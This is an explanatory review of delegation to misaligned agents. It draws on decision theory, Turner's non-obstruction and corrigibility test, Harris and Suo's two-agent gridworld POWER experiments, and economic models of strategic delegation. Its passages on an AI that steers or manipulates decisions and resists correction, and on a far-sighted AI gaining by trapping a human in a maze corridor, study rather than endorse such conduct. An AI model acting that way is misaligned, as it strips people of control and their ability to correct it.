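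Kleinberg and Kleinberg show that a suitable minimum standard gives the principal at least half of what it would expect from choosing among all n candidates itself, however the agent ranks them. The guaranteed share rises to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, if the two parties' rewards are independent and ties have zero probability. The principal must know how many candidates the agent examines and how their value to the principal varies to set the standard, but it doesn't need to know what the agent gains from them.

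In the nine-outcome example, suppose the principal has no options of its own and accepts only proposals worth at least 0.774 to it. The probability that at least one outcome is worth that much is 1 − 0.774⁹, or about 0.9. So the principal expects at least 0.774 × 0.9 = 0.697, even if the agent always proposes the acceptable outcome that is worst for the principal. That is more than the 0.667 it would expect from choosing between two outcomes itself. If the agent's goal is unrelated to the principal's, an accepted proposal is worth 0.887 on average, and the principal expects about 0.80.

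The proof compares the principal to a gambler who sees n prizes one at a time and must take each on the spot or lose it. Mathematicians had already shown that a gambler who takes the first prize above a well-chosen threshold wins, on average, at least half as much as someone who sees all the prizes in advance. In delegation, the agent in effect goes down its own list of favourites and proposes the first one that meets the principal's threshold, so the agent's ranking corresponds to the order in which the prizes arrive. Since the gambler's guarantee holds even if the good prizes tend to come last, the principal's holds even if the agent ranks the principal's favourites last.

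Still, this doesn't cover every hostile agent, because the model assumes that the agent never does worse when its proposal is accepted than when it is refused. That assumption fits a company that wants some merger approved, but an agent that would rather see the principal get nothing could propose nothing.

The minimum standard is also a commitment, like locking the steering wheel in Chicken. Once the agent has made a proposal worth 0.7, a principal whose only alternative is worth 0 would prefer to accept it, even if it falls below the standard. If the agent expects the principal to give in, it can go back to proposing its favourite.

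*Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, a survey of this field (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025), reports that if the principal can only allow or forbid actions in advance, without seeing how good the proposed one turned out to be, no rule guarantees it a fixed share of the value it would get by choosing with full information. The same is true if the principal can check proposals but doing so uses resources. A principal that knows nothing about the distribution of possible values can't get such a guarantee from a single agent either.

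The survey traces the field to the economist Bengt Holmström, who studied principals that restrict an agent to a range of permitted actions. He found that a principal should give an agent more freedom the more closely their preferences match.

### When the agent knows more

In the two-against-nine example, the principal knows what its own options are worth, but people often delegate because the agent has a better idea of this than they do. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when to hand decisions to an AI system that is better informed but imperfectly aligned. They consider the agent's alignment (how closely its goal matches the principal's), accuracy (how good its beliefs are) and reach (which actions and decision problems are open to it).

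In one of their examples, a box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225 with equal probability. Alice can open it and take the contents, or leave it closed and get nothing. The contents are worth −$12.50 on average, so alone she leaves it closed. Bob can first rule out one of the wrong amounts, chosen at random. If he then acted exactly as Alice would with that information, his help would be worth $29.17 to her on average. But Bob values each amount at the square root of its size (with a minus sign for losses), so he sometimes opens the box when Alice wouldn't want him to. This reduces the value of his help to $22.92, so Alice still gains more from his information than she loses from his misalignment.

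Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should hire Bob even for a fee of $50. This is wrong if she only cares about her expected money, because the fee is more than twice what his help is worth. They credit Bob with the losses he avoids by leaving the box closed, and subtract the fee from every possible amount in the box, which makes those avoided losses look larger. Even if Bob charged only when he opened the box, Alice would lose about $2 on average.

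Another of their examples has the opposite result. The box contains −$5, $3 or $8. When Alice decides alone, she always opens it and gets $2 on average. If Bob, who has extra information, decided for her and shared her goal, she would expect $2.33. But whenever Bob opens the box, he gets either $4 more than Alice or $3 less, with equal probability, so he is sometimes too eager to open it and sometimes too reluctant. If he decides, Alice expects $1.92, slightly less than the $2 she expects when she decides herself.

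An agent's reach can matter even if the agent and principal know and want the same things. In a third example, Alice faces one of three boxes at random and expects $0.67. Bob faces one of five, including two good boxes that Alice can't access, and expects $1.90. Alice would gain from delegating even if Bob kept $1 of the $1.90. Herrmann and colleagues point out that even an agent trying to minimise Alice's payoff could be worth using if its worst option for her were better than her own best option. An agent's reach can also make delegation worse for Alice if it exposes her to much worse options.

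### Delegating every decision

Herrmann and colleagues also consider universal delegation, where a principal can delegate every possible decision to an agent without expecting to do worse on any of them. They argue that this requires near-perfect alignment. Their theorem says that if the principal would prefer one action to another after learning the agent's beliefs and goal, the agent must prefer it too. If they disagreed about even one pair of actions, the principal could face a choice between just those two, and she would do better to make it herself.

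Delegating a narrower task requires much less of the agent. In one example, a principal thinks there is a 50% chance of rain, and the agent's forecast is always either 60% or 40%. The principal believes the agent is badly underconfident and forecasts 60% exactly when rain is certain and 40% exactly when rain is impossible. A ticket pays $1 if it rains. At 55 cents, the principal alone wouldn't buy it, while the agent buys it only when it will pay off. At 90 cents, the agent never buys it, though the principal would want to after hearing a 60% forecast. But the principal alone wouldn't buy at 90 cents either, so delegation is still no worse than deciding alone at that price, and the same holds at every other price.

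The theorem assumes that both parties maximise expected utility, that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and goals, that both face the same decision problems, and that the set of possible actions is rich enough. Herrmann and colleagues argue that if broad delegation is this hard with transparent and rational agents, it will be harder with opaque AI systems. This is plausible, but the theorem covers only the idealised case. It also doesn't measure how much the principal loses from a small disagreement. If the principal in the earlier example can reach all nine outcomes itself and p = 0.99, it loses only 0.004 by delegating.

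### More misalignment with everything else fixed

In the examples so far, the principal does worse the more the agent's goal differs from the principal's. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, proves a result of this kind for a principal with a prediction algorithm and a human agent who has additional information. One of her examples is the child protection service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of child maltreatment. Reports with high enough scores are automatically sent for investigation. For the rest, a social worker sees the score and decides whether to investigate.

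Suppose the service wants to investigate whenever the probability of maltreatment is above 30%, while the social worker finds investigations burdensome and starts one only above 50%. They disagree about cases between 30% and 50%. Xu calls a second social worker more misaligned if their range of disagreement with the service contains the first one's and is wider, as it would be if the second investigated only above 60%. She proves that replacing the first with the second never raises the principal's payoff. In the example, the two social workers make the same decisions except between 50% and 60%, where the second doesn't investigate cases that the service wants investigated.

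The result assumes two possible states of the world, two actions, known preferences and no payments that depend on the decision. It also assumes that no one outside the relationship responds to the choice of agent. When a rival does respond, a principal can sometimes do better with an agent whose goal differs from its own. The result also can't be used to rank a social worker who investigates too little against one who investigates too much, because neither interval of disagreement contains the other.

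Misalignment always moves the principal's payoff in the direction one would expect, but better information sometimes doesn't. Suppose the algorithm puts the probability of maltreatment at 60%, and an investigation is worth 0.7 to the principal if there is maltreatment and −0.3 if there isn't. The social worker with the 50% cutoff receives one of two equally likely pieces of private information.

| Social worker's probability afterwards | Decision | Principal expects |
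|---|---|---|
| 55% or 65% | Investigates in both cases | 0.300 |
| 45% or 75% | Investigates only at 75% | 0.225 |
| 25% or 95% | Investigates only at 95% | 0.325 |

In the middle row, the information changes the social worker's decision but would not change the principal's, so the principal would rather the social worker had never received it. Xu shows that this can happen only if the principal has to delegate, because a principal free to act on the algorithm's prediction can always get 0.300 by investigating every such case. This is one reason she warns that rules requiring a human to make the final decision can make that decision worse. Delegating is strictly better than acting alone only if the agent's information could lead the agent to either action and the principal, seeing the same information, would choose the same action in each case.

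### When the principal's goal is uncertain

The calculations so far take the principal's goal as given, but people may not be able to say exactly what they want from an AI system, or may want something else later. In 2020, Turner proposed a test that covers a whole set S of goals they might have. An AI is non-obstructive with respect to S if

V(P, AI on) ≥ V(P, AI off) for every goal P in S

where V is how well people could expect to achieve P if they tried, given their actual abilities. In other words, the gain from switching on the AI must not be negative for any goal in the set.

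In Turner's example, a person without the AI can have either donuts or a dog. If the AI is turned on, it always produces pancakes. This is fine for someone who wants pancakes most, but it obstructs someone who wants a dog. The AI has to follow the same policy whatever the person's goal is, while the person can act differently depending on the goal, so the AI can avoid obstructing many different goals by leaving the person in control. An AI that gave people money and then shut itself down would usually avoid obstructing their goals.

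In the two-against-nine example, an agent that chooses for the principal produces the same outcome whatever the principal wants. For a randomly drawn goal, this outcome is better than both of the principal's own options only one time in three. The agent therefore obstructs about two-thirds of the goals the principal might have, even if it happens to serve the principal's actual goal. An agent obstructs none of these goals if it only makes a proposal and the principal can still judge it and choose either of the original options instead.

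If an AI passes the test for every goal in S, people's average ability to achieve those goals can't fall, however the goals are weighted. But an AI can raise the average without passing the test for every goal, because large gains for some goals can outweigh losses for others. For example, an AI could raise the average by making it much easier to get rich, even if it also made it slightly harder to live quietly.

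Turner uses the test to explain why people would want an AI to be corrigible, meaning it lets them correct it and doesn't manipulate them. Being able to refuse an AI's advice isn't enough if the AI can steer the decision. If someone asks for help choosing shoes and ends up with blue ones no matter what they wanted at first, the AI has obstructed most of the preferences they might have had. An AI that never resists correction can also fail the test by acting too fast for anyone to correct it.

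Whether an AI is non-obstructive depends on what would happen without it, which is difficult to decide. If another AI would otherwise destroy everyone, even an AI that kills everyone counts as non-obstructive, since nobody would have achieved their goals anyway. Turner addresses this by imagining what people could achieve by their own efforts over a limited period, without such disasters.

The test may also be stricter than people want. Suppose an AI persuades a government to study an irreversible project for a year before starting it. The delay could help with almost every goal the government might have, but slightly hurt the few best served by starting at once. Turner would allow a small loss in such cases. He offers non-obstruction as a way to think about what makes an AI safe to switch on, not as a rule for an AI to follow, since nobody can calculate how well people would do at every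 goal they might have.

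## Do agents with unrelated goals come to value opposite things?

Two flatmates share a small kitchen. One wants to bake bread, the other wants to make soup, and neither cares what the other cooks. They may still get in each other's way, because both need the counter and the stove. If instrumental convergence holds, such conflicts should be common. Agents with unrelated terminal goals would still want the same resources and positions, so each would be better placed when the other had less.

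Harris and Suo tested this idea on gridworlds with two agents in *Instrumental convergence* and the posts leading up to it (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022). They knew of no earlier experiments of this kind that measured POWER. They compared two correlations, each ranging from −1 to 1. The reward correlation measures how closely the agents' terminal goals agree, and the POWER correlation measures how closely the agents agree on which states are instrumentally valuable.

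Harris and Suo found a POWER correlation of about −0.5 between agents with unrelated goals (a reward correlation of 0), where one might expect 0. In two other cases, the correlation can be worked out without an experiment. If both agents always receive the same reward, they have the same POWER in every state, so the correlation is 1. If one agent gets 1 − r whenever the other gets r, their POWERs add up to 1 in every state, so the correlation is −1.

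### The human learns first and the AI adapts

A definition of POWER for two agents has to settle how each responds to the other. Rather than choose among Nash equilibria, Harris and Suo let the agents learn one after the other. One agent stands for a human and the other for a powerful AI that learns so much faster that the human seems to stand still. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a pair of reward functions, R_H for the human and R_A for the AI. Each gives every joint state, meaning every pair of positions, a random number between 0 and 1.
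2. Let the AI move at random, and find the human's optimal policy π_H for R_H under those conditions. At this stage the AI represents something nobody has built yet, so the human treats it as part of nature.
3. Freeze π_H, and find the AI's optimal policy π_A for R_A against it.
4. Work out how much reward each agent collects from every joint state when both follow these policies. Repeat with new pairs of reward functions and average the results.

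In symbols:

POWER_H(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over (R_H, R_A) of [V_H(s | π_H, π_A) − R_H(s)]

POWER_A(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over (R_H, R_A) of [V_A(s | π_H, π_A) − R_A(s)]

V_H and V_A are the total discounted rewards that the human and the AI collect from state s, and the factor in front has the same purpose as in the single-agent formula.

The two formulas measure different things. The AI's policy is the best one available against this human, so POWER_A is a maximum, as in the definitions of Turner and of Stavrianos. The human's policy was the best one against an AI that moved at random, and the human keeps it even after the AI stops moving at random. POWER_H therefore measures how well the human does without adapting to the AI's new policy, which may be well below what the human could achieve by adapting.

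### Nine cells and two agents

The first experiments used a 3×3 grid. Both agents moved at the same time and could occupy the same cell, so there were 81 (9 × 9) joint states.

When the goals are identical, the human's POWER is highest with both agents at the centre. If only one can be there, the human's POWER is slightly higher when it is the AI (0.9206 with the AI at the centre and the human in a corner, 0.9139 with the positions reversed). This is probably because the AI makes better use of its options, since it chooses its moves knowing the human's policy, while the human planned for a partner that moves at random.

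When the goals are unrelated, the human and the AI both have the most POWER at the centre, but the human now has more when the AI is in a corner. The correlation between the two agents' POWER across the 81 joint states is about −0.5. Harris and Suo call this *instrumental misalignment by default*, because states that are valuable to one agent tend to be less valuable to the other even though their terminal goals are independent. They conclude that two such agents will, on average, compete. In the opening post of the series, Harris describes the results as direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis.

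The pattern is more one-sided than in the story of the flatmates, though. The negative correlation arises almost entirely because the human has less POWER when the AI has more options. The AI's POWER hardly depends on where the human is, so in this experiment the AI has little general reason to want the human in a corner.

### How much agreement brings the correlation to zero?

Harris and Suo also found that, on the 3×3 grid, the POWER correlation stopped being negative once the correlation between the agents' rewards reached about 0.2. They read this as a sign that it takes real effort to align an AI's goals well enough to overcome the misalignment.

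The number depends heavily on how they produced the partial agreement. For a reward correlation of 0.2, they gave the AI exactly the human's reward function in 20% of draws and an unrelated one in the other 80%. No AI in the experiment had a goal that agreed *slightly* with the human's. Because POWER is an average over draws, each state's POWER is then a weighted average of its values in the two extreme cases:

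POWER at reward correlation β = β × (POWER with identical goals) + (1 − β) × (POWER with unrelated goals)

So the threshold of 0.2 depends on how much POWER varies between states in each extreme case, and on how the two patterns correlate. It doesn't show what a partly aligned AI would do, and Harris and Suo note that the curve depends strongly on their mixing method.

The same reward correlation can have very different consequences for the human, depending on how it arises. Suppose an AI ranks outcomes just as the human does, except that it puts the human's worst tenth at the top. An outcome worth r to the human is worth r + 0.9 to the AI if r is below 0.1, and r − 0.1 otherwise. Both agents' rewards are still uniform between 0 and 1, and the reward correlation is 0.46. If this AI chooses among 99 outcomes, its choice is worth about 0.09 to the human on average. If the AI instead shares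 the human's reward function with probability 0.46 and otherwise has an unrelated one, the reward correlation is again 0.46, but its choice is worth 0.73 to the human on average.

Harris and Suo raise the same problem in general terms. Because an AI pursues its highest rewards, a correlation over all states can look good even when the few states the AI will actually seek out are terrible for the human. They consider the correlation coefficient adequate for illustrating their main ideas on a grid, but useless for measuring alignment in real applications.

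### Mazes and blocked corridors

The second set of experiments used a maze with 31 open cells, which gives 961 joint states. All goals were unrelated. Harris and simonsdsuo varied the discount factor and whether the agents could occupy the same cell. When the agents could not share a cell, one could block another, and 930 joint states remained.

| POWER correlation | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
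|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, so the result isn't limited to the 3×3 grid. But the maze results don't support Harris's earlier suspicion that far-sighted agents would clash more because they all value the same few central cells. When the agents could pass through each other, the far-sighted pair had the weaker negative correlation. When they couldn't, looking further ahead didn't change the correlation.

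For short-sighted agents, the ban on sharing a cell moves the correlation towards zero because it lowers both agents' POWER in the same states, those where they are adjacent and each loses a possible move. In one joint state, the AI stands in a corridor right beside the human, and in another it stands at a junction further away. With sharing allowed, the human's POWER is higher in the first state (0.680 versus 0.653) because the AI has fewer moves in a corridor. With sharing banned, the human's POWER is lower in the first state (0.640 versus 0.651). The AI's POWER also drops when the human is adjacent. These shared losses are enough to raise the correlation without either agent helping the other, although Harris and Suo describe the agents as collaborating to avoid each other.

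A far-sighted AI, unlike a short-sighted one, can use the ban to trap the human in a short dead-end corridor in the upper right of the maze by standing at the corridor's mouth. The human's POWER is much lower when it is in either of the two cells where it can be trapped and the AI is close enough to reach the mouth. The AI's POWER is highest in exactly those joint states, when it is two steps from being able to close off the corridor. These few states help to pull the correlation from −0.32 down to −0.45.

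The AI benefits more from being able to block the corridor than from blocking it, because an agent that sits at the mouth gives up most of its own moves. When a reader asked about negotiators who deliberately limit their own options, Harris replied that on this map the AI prefers keeping its options open to restricting the human's, but still values having the choice. The AI therefore gains from having the extra option of confining the human, as the single-agent argument predicts. This differs from Chicken, where a driver gains by giving up an option.

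Corridor blocking appeared fairly abruptly as Harris and Suo raised the discount factor γ above roughly 0.9, which surprised them. Below that, they saw no sign in the POWER maps that the AI gained from being near the corridor. Some dependence on γ is expected, because the AI must spend several steps getting into position before it gains anything. A reward ten steps away counts for 35% of its value at γ = 0.9 and 90% at γ = 0.99. It is less clear why the change should be sudden. They noticed it while testing different discount factors for their figures and did not publish the data, so it is better treated as an observation to follow up than as evidence of a general threshold.

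It also matters that the human can't learn from being trapped. Its policy is the best one for a maze where the AI moves at random and rarely stays in the same doorway for long. A human who understood what the AI could do might leave the corridor at once or avoid it.

### Where the negative correlation comes from

On the 3×3 grid, and in the maze when the agents could share a cell, neither agent could restrict the other's movements. Harris and Suo found it remarkable that the agents' instrumental goals still conflicted. The conflict comes from the first step of the procedure, in which the reward functions give a number to each *pair* of positions, so each agent's reward depends on where the other one is. When the AI moves one cell, the human faces a new set of rewards for all the cells around it. Harris and Suo mention this indirect interaction in a footnote.

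How much this matters is easiest to see for agents that look only one step ahead, because their POWER can be calculated by hand. Say the human has m possible moves and the AI has n, counting staying put, so there are m × n possible next states. The human expects the AI to move at random, so it picks the move with the highest *average* reward over the AI's n moves. The AI knows which move the human picked and chooses its own favourite among the n remaining states. The AI's POWER is therefore n/(n + 1), the same as for a single agent with n options, wherever the human is.

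From the human's point of view, the AI's choice is as good as random, because their goals are unrelated. The human gets the average it planned for. But an average of five random numbers is usually closer to 1/2 than an average of three, so the human's moves differ less in value when the AI has more moves, and the best of them is worth less. On the 3×3 grid, an agent has three moves in a corner, four on an edge and five at the centre, which gives these values:

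| | AI in a corner | AI on an edge | AI at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human's POWER in a corner | 0.642 | 0.623 | 0.610 |
| Human's POWER on an edge | 0.673 | 0.649 | 0.633 |
| Human's POWER at the centre | 0.695 | 0.668 | 0.650 |
| AI's POWER, wherever the human is | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.833 |

The correlation over all 81 joint states is about −0.6, not far from the −0.5 in the experiment. The same calculation comes close to the maze results for short-sighted agents. For a human with four moves, it gives 0.673 when the AI has three moves and 0.649 when the AI has four. The experimental values were 0.680 with the AI in a corridor and 0.653 with the AI at a junction.

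So for short-sighted agents, most of the effect seems to come from the AI's movements making the human's rewards harder to control. This is a real disadvantage for the human, but the two agents aren't competing for anything scarce. An AI that moved at random would lower the human's POWER just as much.

The correlation vanishes if the agents stop caring about each other's positions. Suppose each agent's reward depends only on its own cell, and neither can block the other. The human's POWER is then some function h(x) of its own cell x, and the AI's is some function a(y) of its own cell y. Every human cell occurs exactly once with every AI cell among the joint states, so

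average of h(x) × a(y) = (average of h) × (average of a)

and the covariance is zero. The POWER correlation is therefore also zero. This holds for every discount factor and on every map. It even holds if both agents like exactly the same cells, so a POWER correlation of zero doesn't mean that their goals are unrelated either.

Researchers who study planning for teams of agents use the term "transition independence" when neither agent can affect the other's movements. *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (2012) defines this as the probability of each joint transition being the product of one probability per agent, each depending only on that agent's own situation and action. Such agents can still be strongly linked through their rewards. *A Bilinear Programming Approach for Multiagent Planning* (2014) covers pairs of agents connected only by a joint reward function. The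 gridworlds in which agents can pass through each other are similar, except that each agent has its own reward function and can see where the other is.

It can make sense for an agent to care where another agent is. A shopkeeper cares whether a competitor opens next door, and a nervous swimmer cares whether the lifeguard is nearby. But in these experiments, how much an agent likes a cell when the other agent is in one place is statistically independent of how much it likes the same cell when the other is a step away. Most goals aren't like that. The baker values the loaf about as much wherever the other flatmate is. If an agent's rewards depended mainly on its own position and only a little on the other's, the other's movements would account for less of its POWER.

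A cleaner test of whether unrelated goals lead to conflict over resources would make each agent care only about which cell it occupies and forbid two agents from occupying the same cell. In the 31-cell maze, two agents with unrelated goals would have the same favourite cell in only one of every 31 draws on average. Any broader conflict would have to come from both agents needing the same corridors and junctions to reach different places, which is much closer to what Bostrom had in mind.

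### If the human could anticipate the AI

The negative correlation also depends on the human not knowing the AI's goal. With the same rewards for pairs of positions and the same one-step horizon, a human who knows the goal and can predict the AI's response to each move has only one next state to consider for each of their m moves. Because the goals are unrelated, the human's rewards in these m states are independent random numbers. The human picks the move with the highest reward, which is m/(m + 1) on average.

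A human in a corner therefore has a POWER of 0.75 wherever the AI is, compared with 0.61 to 0.64 before. The AI's POWER remains n/(n + 1) because it still gets its favourite among n states. Each agent's POWER now depends only on its own number of moves, and the correlation between the two agents' POWER over all joint states is exactly zero.

The calculation covers only one step, and people may never be able to predict a powerful AI this well. But it shows that, at least in the short-sighted case, unrelated goals aren't enough to set the agents' instrumental interests against each other, even when each cares where the other is. The human must also be unable to foresee what the AI will do.

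Harris and Suo chose this assumption to represent an AI that has already become dominant, and they accept that it fits the early stages of AI development less well. It also excludes contests between equals. When a reader asked how the definition would apply to chess, the answer was that it was of little use there, because one player would have to be a human with a fixed strategy facing a superintelligent opponent. Another reader asked whether two agents with identical goals might still arm themselves if neither could be sure of the other's intentions. The model can't be used to answer this, because it assumes that the AI knows the human's policy exactly and that the human never considers that the AI exists.

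Training the human against a random AI first is also an arbitrary choice, and it affects the results. In early tests, Harris and simonsdsuo found that a human trained against an AI with a fixed, predictable policy usually coped worse once the AI began to optimise.

### Is the human worse off than without the AI?

A POWER correlation compares joint states with one another, so it can't show whether the AI's arrival helped or harmed the human. That requires comparing the human's POWER with and without the AI, as with the principal's gain. In Harris and Suo's set-up, the natural baseline is the stage when the AI still moves at random.

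With unrelated goals and a one-step horizon, the difference is exactly zero, because the human expected the average over the AI's moves and still gets it after the AI starts to pursue its own goal. Yet the correlation is −0.6. If the AI also gave the human an extra reward of 0.1 at every step, the human would gain from the AI's presence, but the correlation would still be −0.6, because adding the same amount to every state doesn't change a correlation.

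Over longer horizons the human may well lose POWER, since its policy no longer suits the world it is in. Corridor blocking is the most plausible case. But showing a loss would require measuring the change in POWER. The strength of the negative correlation doesn't indicate the size of the loss, because correlations ignore scale. The correlation can be the same whether a state reduces the human's POWER by half or by a hundredth.

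Agents whose POWER is positively correlated overall can still compete for particular resources. In Harris and Suo's example, two friends playing Minecraft, a video game about mining and building, may benefit so much from building together that their POWER is positively correlated, but still be rivals for a particular block of gold because only one of them can mine it.

The POWER an agent would have in a state also doesn't determine whether the agent goes there. An AI whose favourite joint state has both agents at opposite ends of the maze will go to its own end, even if it would have more POWER elsewhere. The correlation gives every joint state equal weight, including those that agents following their policies would leave at once and never return to.

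### How far the results have been checked

Harris and simonsdsuo describe their findings as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, not as a systematic study. They ran hundreds of experiments and published a handful. They believe that instrumental misalignment by default is fairly robust, but say they could be wrong and that this would be good news. They wanted to see other reward distributions tested, among other things. The rewards in their experiments were uniformly distributed and independent from state to state, whereas real rewards are often sparse, with a few outcomes worth far more than the rest.

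Gladstone AI released the code for the experiments as POWERplay, a toolkit with a function for reproducing any figure in the series. The company hoped that a graduate student with some programming experience could reproduce the earlier results within an hour and have new ones within a week. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication, or a study that uses the toolkit to vary the reward functions or let the human adapt.

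*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) introduces Disempower-Grid, a set of gridworlds with a user, a bystander and an AI assistant. The user and the bystander each have a goal cell and earn a reward of 1 for reaching it, after which the goal moves to another random cell. The researchers train the assistant without taking the bystander into account. They then simulate many possible continuations to estimate the bystander's empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next.

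This design avoids two of the problems with the POWER correlation. The user and the bystander earn rewards for reaching particular cells, not for their positions relative to each other, and the suite tracks each agent's empowerment throughout the assistant's training, so it can measure a loss directly. However, the assistant in Disempower-Grid is there to help the user, and any harm to the bystander is a side effect, whereas the AI in Harris and Suo's experiments pursues an unrelated goal of its own.

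## Is a principal always better off giving its agent its own goal?

If an agent with a different goal can get in its principal's way, the obvious remedy is to choose an agent with the same goal. Political scientists call this the ally principle. They apply it mostly to legislatures, which lack the time or expertise to settle every detail and so delegate powers to government agencies.

### The ally principle

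In the usual models, policy outcomes are points on a line. Suppose a legislature wants the outcome at 0. If it writes the rules itself, events it can't foresee push the outcome 2 units to one side or the other. An agency can foresee those events and offset them exactly, so it delivers the outcome it likes best. An agency that prefers 0.5 misses the legislature's target by 0.5, and one that prefers 1.5 misses it by 1.5. The legislature does better with either agency than by writing the rules itself, and it does best with the first.

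This argument requires agencies that differ only in their preferences. *Spatial Models of Delegation* (Bendor and Meirowitz 2004) derives the ally principle for fully informed agents. *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo 2010) notes that the principle no longer holds in those models if the agents differ in ability or lack some of the relevant information. In the example, a like-minded agency that can't foresee events misses the target by 2, so the legislature prefers the well-informed agency at 1.5. Bendor and Meirowitz also found that surprisingly few results about delegation depend on the principal disliking risk. Many more depend on the assumption, which researchers had mostly ignored, that uncertainty is the same for every policy.

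*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2024) studies how a principal can gain from an agent's bias when the agent has to work for its information and delegation encourages it to find out more. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) shows that the principle can fail for small changes in bias if the world can be in only finitely many states.

Jo adds a failure that occurs even when everyone in the agency is fully informed. In her model, a civil servant sets a policy and a politically appointed boss can then change it, but doing so takes time and effort. Suppose the boss overrides the civil servant only if the outcome would otherwise be more than 1 unit from the boss's ideal, and the civil servant's ideal is at 3. A boss who shares the legislature's ideal of 0 ends up with an outcome at 1, because the civil servant goes as far toward 3 as the boss will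 tolerate. A boss whose ideal is at −1 ends up with an outcome at 0, which is what the legislature wants. In this model, a legislature that can choose any boss never chooses one with its own views, unless the civil servant shares them.

Evidence from real legislatures doesn't settle the question. Nobody has a good measure of what agencies want, so researchers mostly check whether legislatures delegate more when the same party controls the legislature and the executive. Of the studies that Jo reviews, one found that Congress delegates less when different parties control the two, while another found no such pattern in how American states ran a welfare programme between 1935 and 1996. Even a clear pattern wouldn't show which agent a legislature should choose, because choosing an agent is a separate problem from deciding how much freedom to give it. In one model that Jo discusses, if agencies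 are not very competent, a legislature gives more freedom to an agency whose goals are further from its own, but would still prefer an agency with closer goals.

The boss at −1 is useful only because the civil servant anticipates what the boss will do. An agent can be useful in the same way when a rival outside the organisation anticipates the agent's actions.

### A rival who can see the agent's goal

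In economics, strategic delegation means choosing an agent whose goal differs from one's own in order to change how rivals behave. Thomas Schelling described the basic idea in 1960. An extortionist might shrink from hurting someone who refuses to pay, and the victim may know it, but sending a sadist to collect the money makes the threat believable. Schelling thought that putting a military commander of known temperament in charge could work in the same way. In 1985, John Vickers applied the idea to companies and pointed out that when firms' profits depend on one another's decisions, the firms that aim for profit don't always earn the most.

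*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) models two owners who each choose how to reward a manager. The managers then see each other's contracts and decide how much to produce.

Take two firms that sell the same product. The price is a minus their total output, and a minus the cost of making one unit is 12, so each unit earns 12 minus total output. If both managers maximise profit, each produces half of what the other leaves of the 12:

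q₁ = (12 − q₂)/2 and q₂ = (12 − q₁)/2

Each firm therefore makes 4 units, each unit earns 4, and each owner earns 16.

Now suppose the first owner's manager visibly acts as if the unit cost were 3 lower than it is. This manager produces (15 − q₂)/2, so the first firm makes 6 units and the second cuts back to 3. Each unit earns only 3, so the first owner earns 18 and the second earns 9. The first owner, who cares only about profit, therefore earns more by employing a manager who doesn't maximise it.

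The owner gains only because the rival responds. If the rival kept making 4 units, the first manager would make 5.5 and earn the owner 13.75, less than the 16 that an ordinary profit-maximiser would earn. Xu's result that more misalignment never helps the principal doesn't apply here, because a rival reacts.

An owner can create such a manager with a bonus scheme. Fershtman and Judd assume that a manager's pay depends on a weighted mix of profit and sales revenue. Costs reduce profit but not revenue, so a manager paid partly on revenue gives costs less weight. If a unit costs 10, a manager whose pay is weighted 70% on profit and 30% on revenue treats it as costing 7. An owner could also hire a manager with the right temperament, such as one known to enjoy aggressive advertising.

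The second owner can do the same, of course. Let s₁ and s₂ be the amounts by which the two managers underestimate the unit cost. The first firm then makes (12 + 2s₁ − s₂)/3 units, and each unit really earns (12 − s₁ − s₂)/3, so the first owner's profit is

(12 − s₁ − s₂)(12 + 2s₁ − s₂)/9

This is highest when s₁ = 3 − s₂/4. If the second owner sticks with a profit-maximiser, the best s₁ is 3, as before. If both owners choose their best response to each other, s₁ and s₂ are both 2.4. Each firm then makes 4.8 units and earns a profit of 2.4 on each, so each owner earns 11.52, 28% less than if both had left their managers to maximise profit.

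Restricting each owner to two kinds of manager makes the trap easier to see. The first owner's profit comes first in each cell.

| | Second manager maximises profit | Second manager acts as if cost were 2.4 lower |
|---|---|---|
| First manager maximises profit | 16, 16 | 10.24, 17.92 |
| First manager acts as if cost were 2.4 lower | 17.92, 10.24 | 11.52, 11.52 |

The owners face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each earns more with a misaligned manager whatever the other does, but both would earn more if neither had one. Only the owners lose; customers pay 2.4 above cost instead of 4.

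### Visible and hard to change

Like the locked steering wheel in Chicken, a misaligned manager helps the owner only if the rival knows about it. If the second manager wrongly believes that the first maximises profit, the second firm keeps making 4 units and the first owner earns only 13.75.

The rival must also believe that the goal won't change. Once the second firm has cut its output to 3, the first owner would gain by secretly switching to a profit-maximising manager, who would make 4.5 units and earn 20.25 instead of 18. A second manager who suspects this has no reason to cut back so far. An owner can therefore use the goal to influence the rival only if it is visible and difficult to change.

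Fershtman and Judd defend both assumptions. They argue that firms seldom change their managers' contracts, and that managers who face each other repeatedly would presumably learn how their rivals are paid even if nobody published it. Each owner also wants its manager's contract to be known. But the model covers only one round of competition. They left out repeated competition because it has too many equilibria and because working out what managers would infer from one another's behaviour is intractable.

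An owner could also protect itself by giving its manager an order instead of a goal. If the first owner orders an output of exactly 4 whatever happens, the second owner gains nothing by distorting its own manager's goal, because the first manager won't react. The second owner's best reply is to produce 4 as well. So if both owners know demand in advance, one equilibrium is for each to order 4 and earn 16. Fershtman and Judd think owners would probably settle on this equilibrium, since each earns only 11.52 when both distort their managers' goals.

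They argue that their own equilibrium becomes the more plausible one when demand is uncertain, because an owner then wants a manager who can adapt. The rival can exploit this adaptability, since a manager who adjusts output to market conditions also adjusts it when the other firm hires someone more aggressive.

How far owners distort their managers' goals depends on the market. A monopolist has no reason to distort its manager's goal, because it has no rival to influence. With many firms, the distortion is small, because no single manager's goal has much effect on what the others do. In the example, each manager acts as if the cost were about 1.1 lower with ten firms, and about 0.12 lower with a hundred. Uncertainty about the firms' own costs also reduces the distortion, unless their costs tend to rise and fall together.

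### When the better agent is a gentler one

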